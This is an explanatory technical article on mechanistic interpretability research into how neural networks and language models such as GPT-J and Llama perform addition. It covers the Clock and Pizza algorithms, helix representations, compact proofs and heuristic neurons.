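In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can reach much the same result without multiplying the operands. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, one version with normal attention and another with the attention weights fixed so that the layer could only add the two operands' vectors.

The second network starts from the midpoint between the two operands' positions on a circle:

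½(cos α + cos β) = cos((α − β)/2) × cos((α + β)/2)

The same holds for the sines. For 18 and 4 on the period-10 circle, the midpoint lies at 216°, halfway between 288° and 144°. Doubling this angle gives 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position of 22. When the operands are more than half a turn apart, the factor cos((α − β)/2) is negative and the midpoint lies in the direction opposite the average angle, (α + β)/2. Doubling the angle turns that half turn into a full one, so the result is unchanged.

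A network can use absolute values to double an angle approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the Pizza algorithm because the midpoints of input pairs with the same sum lie on a line through the center, in two opposite slices.

The drawback is an extra factor in the score, which becomes |cos((α − β)/2)| × cos(α + β − γ). For 18 and 4 on the period-10 circle, the factor is 0.31. For 18 and 3 it is zero, because these numbers lie opposite each other and their midpoint is the center of the circle. The network then has to use other circles to determine the answer.

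The two trained networks behaved as these formulas predict. In the network with fixed attention, the logit of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the operands. When the researchers left only one circle in its embeddings, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. That network was 32.8 per cent accurate with one circle and 91.4 per cent accurate with three. The rest of its accuracy came from three weaker circles, on which operands that were nearly opposite on the main circles lie close together. The network with normal attention needed only three circles to reach 100 per cent accuracy.

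Zhong and colleagues also mixed fixed and normal attention in different proportions. More normal attention favored the Clock, and wider networks favored the Pizza. However, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clear circles, and the share fell to between 6 and 12 per cent in networks with two to four layers.

The difference between Clock and Pizza may be smaller than it first appeared. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks and the original Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. For one of that network's circles, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the neurons' input, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do in the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock, in which attention alone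 produces the angle of the sum, does not arise in practice. Their finding concerns the neurons' input, while Nanda and colleagues' best evidence concerns the neurons' output, so both can be right.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a description that covers both. It compares the circles to the Chinese remainder theorem, under which, for example, the remainders after division by 4 and by 25 determine a number from 0 to 99. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that lie close together on it, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

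### Neurons as sample points of an integral

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the ReLU neurons double the angle. They studied the version with fixed attention, again modulo 59 and with 512 neurons. Their main network used four circles, and nearly all of its neurons worked mostly on one circle each.

Take the neurons that belong to one circle and call the halfway angle θ = (α + β)/2. Neuron i receives

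A × cos(θ + φᵢ), where A = cos((α − β)/2)

The factor A is the same for the whole group, while the phase φᵢ is the neuron's own and stays fixed after training. ReLU then cuts off the negative values. Yip and colleagues found that the neuron's effect on candidate n is proportional to cos(γ + 2φᵢ), with a phase almost exactly twice the input phase. The group therefore adds the following to the candidate's logit, apart from a constant:

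|A| × Σ wᵢ × ReLU(cos(θ + φᵢ)) × cos(γ + 2φᵢ)

Here wᵢ measures the strength of neuron i. If A is negative, all the input phases shift by half a turn, which makes almost no difference when the phases cover the whole circle evenly.

They do cover it fairly evenly. On one of the four circles the average gap between neighboring phases was 0.054 radians, which corresponds to about 116 neurons. We can picture each neuron as a narrow rectangle under a curve, placed at φᵢ, with wᵢ as its width and the product of the other two factors as its height. The total area of the rectangles approximates the area under the curve, so the sum is close to an integral over the full circle:

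∫ ReLU(cos(θ + φ)) × cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(α + β − γ)

The right side is the readout of the Clock algorithm. To derive it, substitute ψ = θ + φ, which turns the second factor into cos(2ψ − (2θ − γ)). This equals cos 2ψ cos(2θ − γ) + sin 2ψ sin(2θ − γ). The sin 2ψ term integrates to zero over the circle because its values at ψ and −ψ are opposite. The remaining term is cos(2θ − γ) times the integral of cos ψ cos 2ψ from −90° to 90°, where cos ψ is positive and ReLU leaves it unchanged. That integral is ⅔, and 2θ is α + β.

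The bend in ReLU is essential because it distorts the incoming wave, adding overtones that include one at twice the frequency. The doubled output phase makes this overtone add up across the group, while the other parts of the neurons' outputs largely cancel. A single neuron gives a poor estimate of the sum, but the group doesn't have to be large. The total for the right candidate can be 18 per cent too high with eight evenly spaced neurons, 4 per cent with sixteen, and less than 0.1 per cent with 116. In the real network the error was between 3 and 5 per cent, so most of it must come from uneven phases and widths.

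Later work explains how such groups arise and how regular they have to be. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phases and even spacing in a network that adds modulo 23. Before training, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest, with phases closest to the doubled relation, grows fastest and eventually dominates the neuron. Most of the theory assumes neurons that square their input, while the experiments used ReLU. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that random phases also work for ReLU neurons. If each neuron has an independent random phase for each operand, and its output phase is the sum of the two, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

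Yip and colleagues' formula still contains the Pizza factor |A|, but the Clock formula fits the complete network's logits better, explaining 98 per cent of their variance compared with 86 per cent for the Pizza formula. The researchers traced the difference to a weaker second wave, at twice the main frequency, in most of the neurons. This wave adds a term proportional to −cos(α − β) × cos(α + β − γ), which raises the right answer's logit most when the operands lie opposite each other and the main contribution vanishes.

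The integral can also be used to bound the error without running the network on every pair. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2 and worked with the second part, which produces the doubled angle. The curve that the rectangles approximate has a slope of at most 2, so at any point a rectangle's height differs from the curve by at most twice the distance from that point to the neuron's phase. Adding up these differences over all the rectangles, plus an allowance for phases that are not exactly doubled, gives a bound that holds for every a, b and n. The computation needed to find this bound grows with the number of neurons, rather than with the number of neurons times the number of inputs.

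For the four circles, the guaranteed limits on the error were between 48 and 70 per cent of the integral's average size. An explanation that predicted nothing would have an error of 100 per cent, so the integral accounts for a real part of the computation. The limits are more than ten times as large as the measured errors because they assume that the errors of all the rectangles add up, whereas in the network overestimates of the area in some places partly cancel underestimates in others.

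The result holds in many networks, but not all. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all their neurons. In those 100, the measured errors stayed below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the circles.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

The bound applies an idea from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). A compact proof guarantees a minimum level of performance for a particular trained network, with much less computation than testing every input. It consists of a general mathematical argument and a calculation on the network's weights. Its length is roughly the number of operations in that calculation, and its tightness is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

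Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers without MLP layers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks pay far more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. The table gives averages over 151 networks for three kinds of proof:

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
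| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network. The second uses the fact that if a network of this design is right on certain simpler inputs, it must also be right on a mixed one. The third relies on the explanation of how the network attends and copies, and its guarantee is weaker where that explanation is only approximately true. Among proofs of the same length, networks that matched the explanation more closely tended to get better guarantees.

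A compact proof therefore tests whether an explanation is both short and accurate, the two qualities *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) emphasizes when describing the method. It is also stricter than the faithfulness score, because a proof must assume the worst values the unexplained parts could take, not their averages. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used such proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that learn a generalization of modular addition, and argued that earlier explanations left part of the behavior unexplained.

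By this standard, the account by Yip and colleagues is incomplete. Their bound leaves out the x/2 part of ReLU, the biases and the weaker waves, so it does not guarantee any accuracy for the whole network. The account does show that more than a hundred neurons can have one short explanation, even though each neuron alone predicts the answer poorly.

### From small networks to language models

The training of these networks favored a tidy solution. They learned a single task over thousands of passes, with a rule called weight decay steadily shrinking the weights. Nanda and colleagues found that the circles had largely formed before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, and that the jump came while weight decay was removing what the network had memorized. Without weight decay or similar regularization, their networks did not show this late jump. A language model learns arithmetic alongside everything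 else in its training text, and it may keep memorized answers and partial rules as well as any general method.

The task is also different, because only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 matters. A language model has dozens of layers, and errors can build up from one to the next. Gross and colleagues had this problem even within a single layer. Simplifying several matrices at once left a small error in each, but the worst possible combination of these errors was so large that the guarantee became worthless.

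Finding the explanations also took a lot of manual work. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing proofs as the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models, and explores whether a separately trained network that breaks activations into simpler units could supply the explanation instead.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds numbers with the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step where the model would multiply the sines and cosines.

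## Evidence that GPT-J adds with a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their proposal on all 10,000 sums a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia 6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent. The models did much better with a short instruction before the sum, such as "Output ONLY a number." All three made more mistakes when the numbers were larger. Although Llama is far more accurate, most of the analysis concerns GPT-J because its simpler neurons are easier to interpret.

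### One line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied the vectors at the number tokens after layer 0, the first of GPT-J's 28 layers. The Fourier transform of the vectors for 360 consecutive numbers had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The period-2 spike disappeared when they used 361 numbers, but this reflects the method more than the model, because a transform over an odd count of numbers has no frequency of exactly ½. They also found a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost evenly on a line. The line breaks at 100, so GPT-J seems to store three-digit numbers differently.

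A circle combined with a line at right angles to it gives a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A generalized helix has several circles that share one line. The formula is

h(a) = C × B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the vector at the token for a, and B(a) is a list of nine numbers that depend only on a. The matrix C assigns a direction in the residual stream to each entry in the list. For 17, the list is [17, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48, 0.88]. The third entry is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine terms contribute to h(a). Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the first three periods based on the spikes. They added 100 because it was also strong and because they expected a model trained on decimal text to use it.

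To fit C, they first used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the 100 directions in which the vectors vary most. They then used linear regression to find the 100 × 9 matrix that best predicts the values along those directions from B(a), and reversed the PCA step to get C. They repeated this at every layer. Because attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, the vector at the first operand depends only on a and the fixed instruction. The data at each layer is therefore 100 vectors of 100 values each, or 10,000 values. The fit has 900 coefficients per layer, which is more than "nine parameters" suggests but far fewer than the values it has to match.

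In the fitted matrix, circles with longer periods tend to be larger, which partly makes up for how close neighboring numbers are on the period-100 circle. The nine directions are nearly at right angles to one another, except that the direction for the line overlaps with the one for the period-100 sine.

### Replacing the model's vectors with the formula

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, which a good fit alone does not show, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the formula into the model. For example, while GPT-J is computing 50 + 4, they replace the vector at the token for 50 at one layer with the formula's vector for 18, and measure how much the logit of 22 rises. Because the new vector replaces the old one completely, the model gets only the information about 18 that the helix captures. They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of prompts and used only sums that the model normally gets right.

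They compared the helix with the model's real vector for 18 and with three substitutes of similar size. One kept only the nine strongest PCA directions of the real vector. Another used the four circles without the line. The last was a polynomial in a up to the ninth power, which can follow a smooth curve but does not repeat. They also ran the test on five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise in the right answer's logit that the real vector produced at any layer of GPT-J, and the largest rises for the helix and the substitutes as percentages of it:

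| Task | Real vector | PCA | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 74% | 86% | 82% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 83% | 95% | 88% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 96% | 83% | 78% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 85% | 66% | 62% | 62% |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 102% | 113% | 114% | 90% |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 71% | 68% | 65% | 44% |

For addition, the helix reproduces 86 per cent of the real vector's effect, and PCA reproduces less than three quarters. PCA keeps whatever varies most, whether or not the model uses it, so the helix must be closer to what GPT-J uses for sums. The circles do almost as well without the line, which makes sense for the operands because the period-100 circle alone gives every number from 0 to 99 its own point. The line matters more for the answer, which can be as large as 198, because 22 and 122 fall at the same points on the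 circles.

PCA beats the helix on division, multiplication and the equation. On division, the polynomial does as well as the helix, perhaps because the rounded quotient depends mainly on a number's size. In the equation, the model only has to copy a, yet the helix achieves just 68 per cent of the real vector's effect. Number tokens evidently carry information that the helix misses, though addition seems to need little of it.

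A regression with this many coefficients might fit anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several controls on the addition task. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no causal effect. When they fitted the formula to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched with the other 20 per cent, the helix still worked better than PCA. It also worked for the second operand. They also fitted a period-100 helix without any number ending in 3, and 93 landed between 89 and 95, close to its correct position. Removing the helix directions from the stream at the operand did about as much damage as removing the whole vector.

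The results for the operands were similar in Pythia and Llama. In Pythia, the best period for a fit with one circle was 100. The best periods were 10 and 100 for two circles, and 5, 10 and 100 for three.

GPT-J has a number line as well as circles, but the line by itself is too imprecise for reliable addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a line to GPT-J's number vectors and adding numbers by adding their positions on the line. For answers below 100, fewer than 20 per cent of the sums came out right, compared with more than 80 per cent for GPT-J. The line accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variance (an R² of 0.997), but over the range from 0 to 99 that still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 per number, which is more than the distance between neighboring numbers.

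### How the helices reach the last token

The formula also describes the vector at the last token, with a + b in place of a. Kantamneni and Tegmark measured two kinds of effect to find out which components put the sum there. A component's total effect is what ordinary activation patching measures. Its direct effect is the part that reaches the logits without passing through any later component. A component with a high total effect but a low direct effect mainly influences the logits through later components.

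GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching the 20 most important ones gave 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark sorted these 20 by what they write and by how much of their effect is direct:

| Heads | Number | Layers | Attend to | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operand heads | 11 | 9–14, plus one each in 16 and 18 | The two operands | The helices of a and b, mostly for later MLPs |
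| Mixed heads | 4 | 15–18 | The operands and the last token | All three helices, for later MLPs |
| Sum heads | 5 | 24–26, plus one in 19 | The last token | The helix of a + b, straight to the logits |

They then replaced each head's output with the helices the table assigns to it. This kept almost 80 per cent of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs, or roughly two thirds of the effect of all 448 heads. When they removed the mixed category and assigned every head to one of the other two types, the replacement still kept 70 per cent of the 20 heads' effect.

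Mamidanna and colleagues obtained a compatible result. When they let GPT-J's last token draw on earlier tokens only in layers 9 to 16, the model still solved 64.7 per cent of the additions it normally gets right. The restriction blocks the heads in layer 18 that bring in operands, which may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

The MLP layers matter more than the heads. Patching eleven of them, layers 14 to 27 without 15, 24 and 25, gave 95 per cent of the effect of patching all 28. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix of a + b describes the MLP outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect is indirect. From layer 19 on, the helix describes the outputs less well, and more of their effect goes directly to the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum and that MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answer tokens.

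### Formulas for 4,587 neurons

Each MLP layer in GPT-J has 16,384 neurons, too many to patch one by one. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the neuron changes the output. They kept the top 1 per cent, 4,587 neurons, and set each of the others to its average value. The model still answered 80 per cent of the prompts correctly. Almost three quarters of the neurons they kept are in the eleven important MLP layers.

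They judged the neurons by accuracy because logits were misleading. Setting some neurons to their mean values raised the right answer's logit on average but did not make the model more accurate. They suspect that the change raised the logit a lot on some prompts and not at all on others.

The next step was to describe what each neuron reads. A neuron's preactivation is the weighted sum that it takes of the stream before applying its nonlinear function. Plotted over all values of a and b, the preactivations of the top neurons form regular stripes, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted each one with

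N(a, b) = Σₜ [cₜ × t + Σ_T c_Tt × cos(2π(t − d_Tt)/T)]

where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T for the four periods. Each neuron has its own constants c, which set the strength of a term, and d, which shift its wave. That makes 27 constants for a pattern of 10,000 values. The formula fitted the more important neurons better.

When the researchers replaced the real preactivations with the fitted values, with all other neurons still at their average, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance. If that share holds for the full set of 4,587 neurons, the model would answer about 60 per cent of the prompts correctly. The terms in a and b dominate the formulas for neurons before layer 19, and the terms in a + b dominate from layer 19 on.

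The 75 per cent result is good evidence about what the neurons take as input, but weaker evidence that GPT-J adds in the proposed way. The formulas contain a + b as a ready-made term, so a neuron in layer 22 receives the correct sum from the experimenters whether or not the neurons in layers 14 to 18 have produced it. The result therefore doesn't show whether those earlier layers combine two helices into one.

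### The step that nobody isolated

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the neurons in layers 14 to 18 take in mainly the helices of a and b, and that their layers output the helix of a + b. They do not know how the model computes the output helix from the input helices. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm, but could not find that computation in GPT-J.

The evidence doesn't show how GPT-J computes the products that the Clock needs, which is the step that would distinguish the Clock from its rivals. Those products would have to arise in the neurons' nonlinear function or in the four mixed attention heads. The Pizza algorithm also ends with the sum on a circle, so a helix for a + b at the last token is compatible with both algorithms. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this helix as compelling evidence for the Clock in all three models, though they allow that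 the Clock could be one of several methods the models use together. The evidence seems to support the more modest claim that GPT-J represents the operands and the sum on circles and uses those circles to produce its answer.

### Why GPT-J is often off by ten

GPT-J's mistakes give this claim some further support. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9 per cent were too high by exactly 10. If the errors came from failing to carry, answers should be too low by 10 mainly when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind. This fits the Clock algorithm, which has no carrying step because it adds angles on the period-100 circle.

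Another reason circles would lead to errors of 10 is that answers 10 apart have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. If all four circles have equal weight in the Clock's score, the right answer scores 4, an answer that is off by 10 scores 3.81, and an answer that is off by 1 scores only 1.12. Only the period-100 circle and the line can distinguish the right answer from one that is off by 10.

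GPT-J's logits have this shape. Their strongest period across the candidates from 0 to 198 was most often 10. They also tend to slope downward, which favors smaller numbers and would explain why answers are more often too low than too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the pattern to the 693 neurons that account for 80 per cent of the direct effect. Most of these neurons raise and lower the logits of the answer tokens periodically, often with the same period at which they read the helix. A period of 200 was also common, which could help separate answers below 100 from the rest.

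They conclude that GPT-J probably makes these mistakes when it reads the answer off the helix. They did not test this by intervening, and an imprecise helix would cause the same errors. With the score above, an error of more than 18° on the period-100 circle makes an answer that is off by 10 score higher than the right one.

### Weaker evidence in Llama

The helix of a + b fits Pythia's last token well, but in a blog post about their work, Kantamneni and Tegmark call it "a considerably worse fit" in Llama 3.1 8B. This may be partly because of the periods they chose. *Arithmetic in the Wild* later found neurons in Llama that combine the operands separately for each period, and some of these neurons use periods of 20 and 50, which the helix formula doesn't include.

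*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad et al., 2026) examined the last token of the same three models and asked which shape best describes each quantity in a sum, such as an operand, its last digit or the total. It scored each shape by how probable it makes the data, which penalizes unnecessary flexibility. For addition in GPT-J, the best shape was a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) in 161 of 203 cases and a torus (which combines two circles of different periods) in the other 42. An ordinary helix, which has only one circle, was never the best shape. The comparison did not include the generalized helix with four circles, so the results refine that account more than they contradict it.

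Kumar and colleagues also found that these shapes are rarely specific to one quantity. In 147 of 171 cases for GPT-J addition, the evidence for a shape did not grow stronger when they removed the directions for related quantities, so they classify those shapes as inherited. A circle fitted to the sum's last digit may therefore partly reflect the operands.

They then tested how much the models depend on each shape. Removing all the directions that encode a quantity lowered GPT-J's accuracy on addition by 21.5 percentage points on average, and removing only the directions of the fitted shape lowered it by 15.0. In Pythia the losses were 15.5 and 6.7 points, and in Llama 6.3 and 2.0. The shape accounts for 70 per cent of the effect in GPT-J but only 32 per cent in Llama. Each fitted shape could occupy at most five directions, but four circles and a line need eight, so some of the shortfall may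 come from circles it left out.

*Beyond the Readout* reports a more favorable result for Llama from a different test. Among the directions that control the answer in Llama 3.1 8B, those closest to Fourier features recover 84 per cent of the full effect. In Gemma 4 12B, a 2026 model that writes numbers digit by digit, they recover only 23 per cent. Kantamneni and Tegmark had expected models with single-digit tokens to need additional methods to combine the digits.

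They suspect that Llama's gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums, make other ways of adding possible. They also cite work by Nikankin and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, where the neurons most important for addition have activation patterns unlike those in GPT-J.

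## Neurons that each apply a partial rule

In Llama 3 8B, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is most active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. On "226 - 68 =" it adds a little to the logit of the correct answer, 158, but also to the logits of 157 and 171. Nikankin and colleagues call this a heuristic neuron because it applies a simple rule that narrows down the answer without determining it. They propose that the model answers by using a "bag of heuristics", meaning that it adds up the outputs of many such neurons, in no particular order and with no procedure that coordinates them.

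The bag of heuristics proposal is that a model has memorized many rules, each of which covers many sums. It lies between two simpler proposals, that the model memorized the answer to every sum and that it learned a general method such as the Clock algorithm.

### Which neurons matter

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, with operands from 0 to 300. They gave the models each problem without instructions or worked examples, so that the components they found would concern only arithmetic. The two older models do badly here. GPT-J correctly answers 23 per cent of the additions and 9 per cent of the subtractions, although it adds well when the numbers are below 100 and the prompt includes a short instruction. Llama 3 8B correctly answers 97 per cent of the additions, 96 per cent of the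 subtractions, 84 per cent of the multiplications and 92 per cent of the divisions.

The circuit that reached an average faithfulness of 0.96 in Llama 3 8B contained whole MLP layers. To narrow it down, the researchers patched individual neurons at the last position and ranked them by their average effect on the answer. The top 200 neurons in each of the last sixteen layers were enough to keep faithfulness high.

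Each operation has its own list of 3,200 important neurons. On average, two operations share about 70 per cent of the neurons on each list, which is 54 per cent of all the neurons that appear on at least one of the two lists.

The first MLP layer, which works on each number token separately, also needs only about 1 per cent of its neurons. One of them fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100 and a third for numbers ending in 8. Neurons in later layers can build their rules from such features.

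### Five kinds of rule

Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activation of the important neurons for every pair of operands and looked for recognizable patterns. They found five kinds:

| Kind of rule | The neuron fires when | Example in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Layer 31, neuron 9208: additions with a result from 250 to 300 |
| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Layer 17, neuron 1463: additions in which an operand leaves 2 after division by 5 |
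| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | Layer 31, neuron 2919: additions whose result has 6 as its tens digit |
| Identical operands | Both operands are the same | Layer 30, neuron 8806: subtractions of a number from itself |
| Several results | The result belongs to a small set (division only) | Layer 24, neuron 9306: divisions with the result 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

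Heuristics can be direct or indirect. A direct heuristic depends on both operands, and its output vector promotes answers that fit the rule. Neuron 8806, for example, fires when the operands are equal and promotes 0 most strongly. An indirect heuristic depends on one operand, and the numbers it promotes often have no visible connection with the rule. Neuron 360 in layer 16 fires on subtractions whose second operand ends in 8, but the numbers it promotes most strongly are 369, 271 and 761. Later layers probably use its output as information.

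Some of the rules don't obviously fit a method based on decimal circles. In multiplication, neuron 9988 in layer 30 fires when a factor is a multiple of 13, and the ten numbers it promotes most are all multiples of 13. The rule is correct because a product is divisible by 13 whenever one of its factors is, but it helps with only a small share of multiplications. We would expect a neuron like this in a bag of heuristics.

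In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng et al. use a different method and reach a similar view of multiplication. They conclude that models first learn easy shortcuts that depend on few input tokens, then add more complex ones, and never learn the algorithm itself.

### From 226 and 68 to 158

When the prompt is "226 - 68 =", neuron 360 in layer 16 responds because 68 ends in 8, and other neurons respond because 226 is even. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 raises the logits of the numbers from 150 to 180, and other direct heuristics can favor numbers with the right remainder or digits.

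Together, such rules can single out one number. As a simplified example, suppose four rules apply, each implemented by ten neurons, and every neuron adds 0.4 to the logits of the numbers that fit its rule. Each rule then adds 4, so a number that fits all four gains 16, compared with 12 for a number that fits only three. In the real model, the contributions are unequal and some favor wrong answers.

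| Rule for the result | 158 | 168 | 156 | 153 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Even | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Remainder 3 after division by 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Tens digit 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Only 158 satisfies all four rules. The next most likely answers each break one rule, so 158 is about 55 times as likely as any one of them. Without the tens-digit neurons, 158 would tie with 168 and 178.

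The calculation assumes that neurons can respond to properties of the result. A neuron can detect a large result from the rough sizes of the two operands, but it can detect that the result leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 only if something has already combined the operands' remainders, a step the rules don't describe.

### How a neuron gets its label

To sort thousands of neurons, Nikankin and colleagues wrote a program that compares each neuron with each rule. For neuron 12439 and the rule "result between 150 and 180", it works as follows:

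1. Record the neuron's activation on every subtraction with operands from 0 to 300 and a result of at least 0. There are about 45,000 of these.
2. Multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer. The program skips this step for indirect heuristics.
3. Count the subtractions that fit the rule, which is about 4,200, and select the same number of subtractions with the highest values from step 2.
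4. Calculate what share of the selected subtractions fit the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

In this case, about 2,500 of the 4,200 selected subtractions have to fit the rule for a neuron to pass the test. For a neuron unrelated to the rule, only about 9 per cent would fit, so passing is good evidence. The program gave at least one label to 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. The researchers found no clearly identifiable patterns in the unlabelled neurons they examined.

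The threshold is much easier to meet for broad rules. One such rule is that the second operand lies between 0 and 100. About 56 per cent of the subtractions fit it, because a small second operand leaves more choices for the first. A neuron unrelated to the rule would therefore score about 0.56, and a slight tendency to follow the rule would be enough for it to get the label. The program also tries many rules on each neuron, including 83 remainder rules for each operand and 83 for the result.

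Nikankin and colleagues had no independent record of what the neurons do, so they chose a threshold of 0.6 after estimating by hand how many labels would be wrong or missing at different thresholds. Even a correct label can be imprecise. For example, they label neuron 1647 in layer 29 as responding to results divisible by 8, but the ten numbers it promotes most are all divisible by 16.

In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to the 320 neurons with the strongest effect on addition in Llama 3 8B and could label only 66. Their rules covered only single digits of the result and left out ranges, remainders and operands, so this does not contradict the figure of 91 per cent, but it does show how much the share of labeled neurons depends on the list of rules.

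### Removing the neurons

A label describes when a neuron is active, but not whether the model needs it. Nikankin and colleagues tested this in two knockout experiments.

In the first test, they took one rule at a time and set all neurons with that label to zero. They then tested the model on 100 sums that fit the rule and 100 that did not, all of which it normally gets right. Accuracy on the sums that fit the rule fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. It usually fell less on the others.

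Without the neurons for a given rule, the model still correctly answered about two thirds of the sums that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons. Some neurons don't fire on sums that fit their rule, so removing them doesn't affect those sums. Each sum also fits several rules, so the remaining neurons still support the right answer.

The difference between the two groups of sums comes partly from how the neurons were labeled. The program chose neurons that are most active on sums that fit their labels, so setting them to zero changes the residual stream more on those sums. The experiment still shows that their activity matters for the answer.

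In the second experiment, the researchers started from a single sum and used its operands and correct result to work out which rules applied. They then removed the neurons with the highest scores for those rules. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen neurons whose rules did not apply. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they removed the neurons whose rules applied. This result is better evidence for the labels than the first experiment, because the researchers could predict which neurons a particular sum depends on.

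### Wrong answers and early training

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that when Llama 3 8B gets a sum wrong, the neurons with a rule for that sum are present but promote the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers to test whether a model that uses a bag of heuristics fails because too few neurons have a rule for the sum. The sums with wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, but slightly less support for the right answer. The researchers measured support by adding up each neuron's activation times the logit that its output vector gives to that answer.

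The difference was small, and the measure doesn't include support for competing answers. A model answers wrongly when another number has a higher logit than the right answer, so the same support for the right answer can be enough for one sum and too little for another. Nikankin and colleagues also contrast the model's errors with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a model that carries out an algorithm imprecisely makes errors too.

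They next asked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method during training. They could check this in Pythia 6.9B because its developers published copies of the model from many stages of training. The researchers examined it every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, when it first did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the end at step 143,000.

The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each stage, the researchers measured faithfulness first with all of that stage's heuristic neurons, then with only those that kept the same rule until the end. On average, the lasting neurons accounted for 79 per cent of the heuristics' total contribution. At every stage, removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a given sum was also enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

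These results make it unlikely that Pythia first added with entirely different neurons. But Pythia never became good at arithmetic, and a model that adds reliably may have developed differently. At the end of training, Pythia got 30 per cent of additions, 4 per cent of subtractions and 27 per cent of multiplications right. It got 75 per cent of divisions right, but half of the division problems have the answer 0.

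### Turning 136 into 137

Du and colleagues worked mainly on addition in Llama 3 8B, with results up to 999. Setting their 320 neurons to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, while setting 320 random neurons to zero left it at 92.1 per cent. Because a model with missing neurons can fail for many reasons, they also tried the harder task of turning the right answer into a particular wrong one.

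They then trained three linear classifiers to predict the units, tens and hundreds digits of the result, respectively, from the 320 activations. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Only 66 of the 320 neurons had passed the test for a single-digit rule, so much of the information about a digit seems to lie in combinations of neurons that follow no clear digit rule individually.

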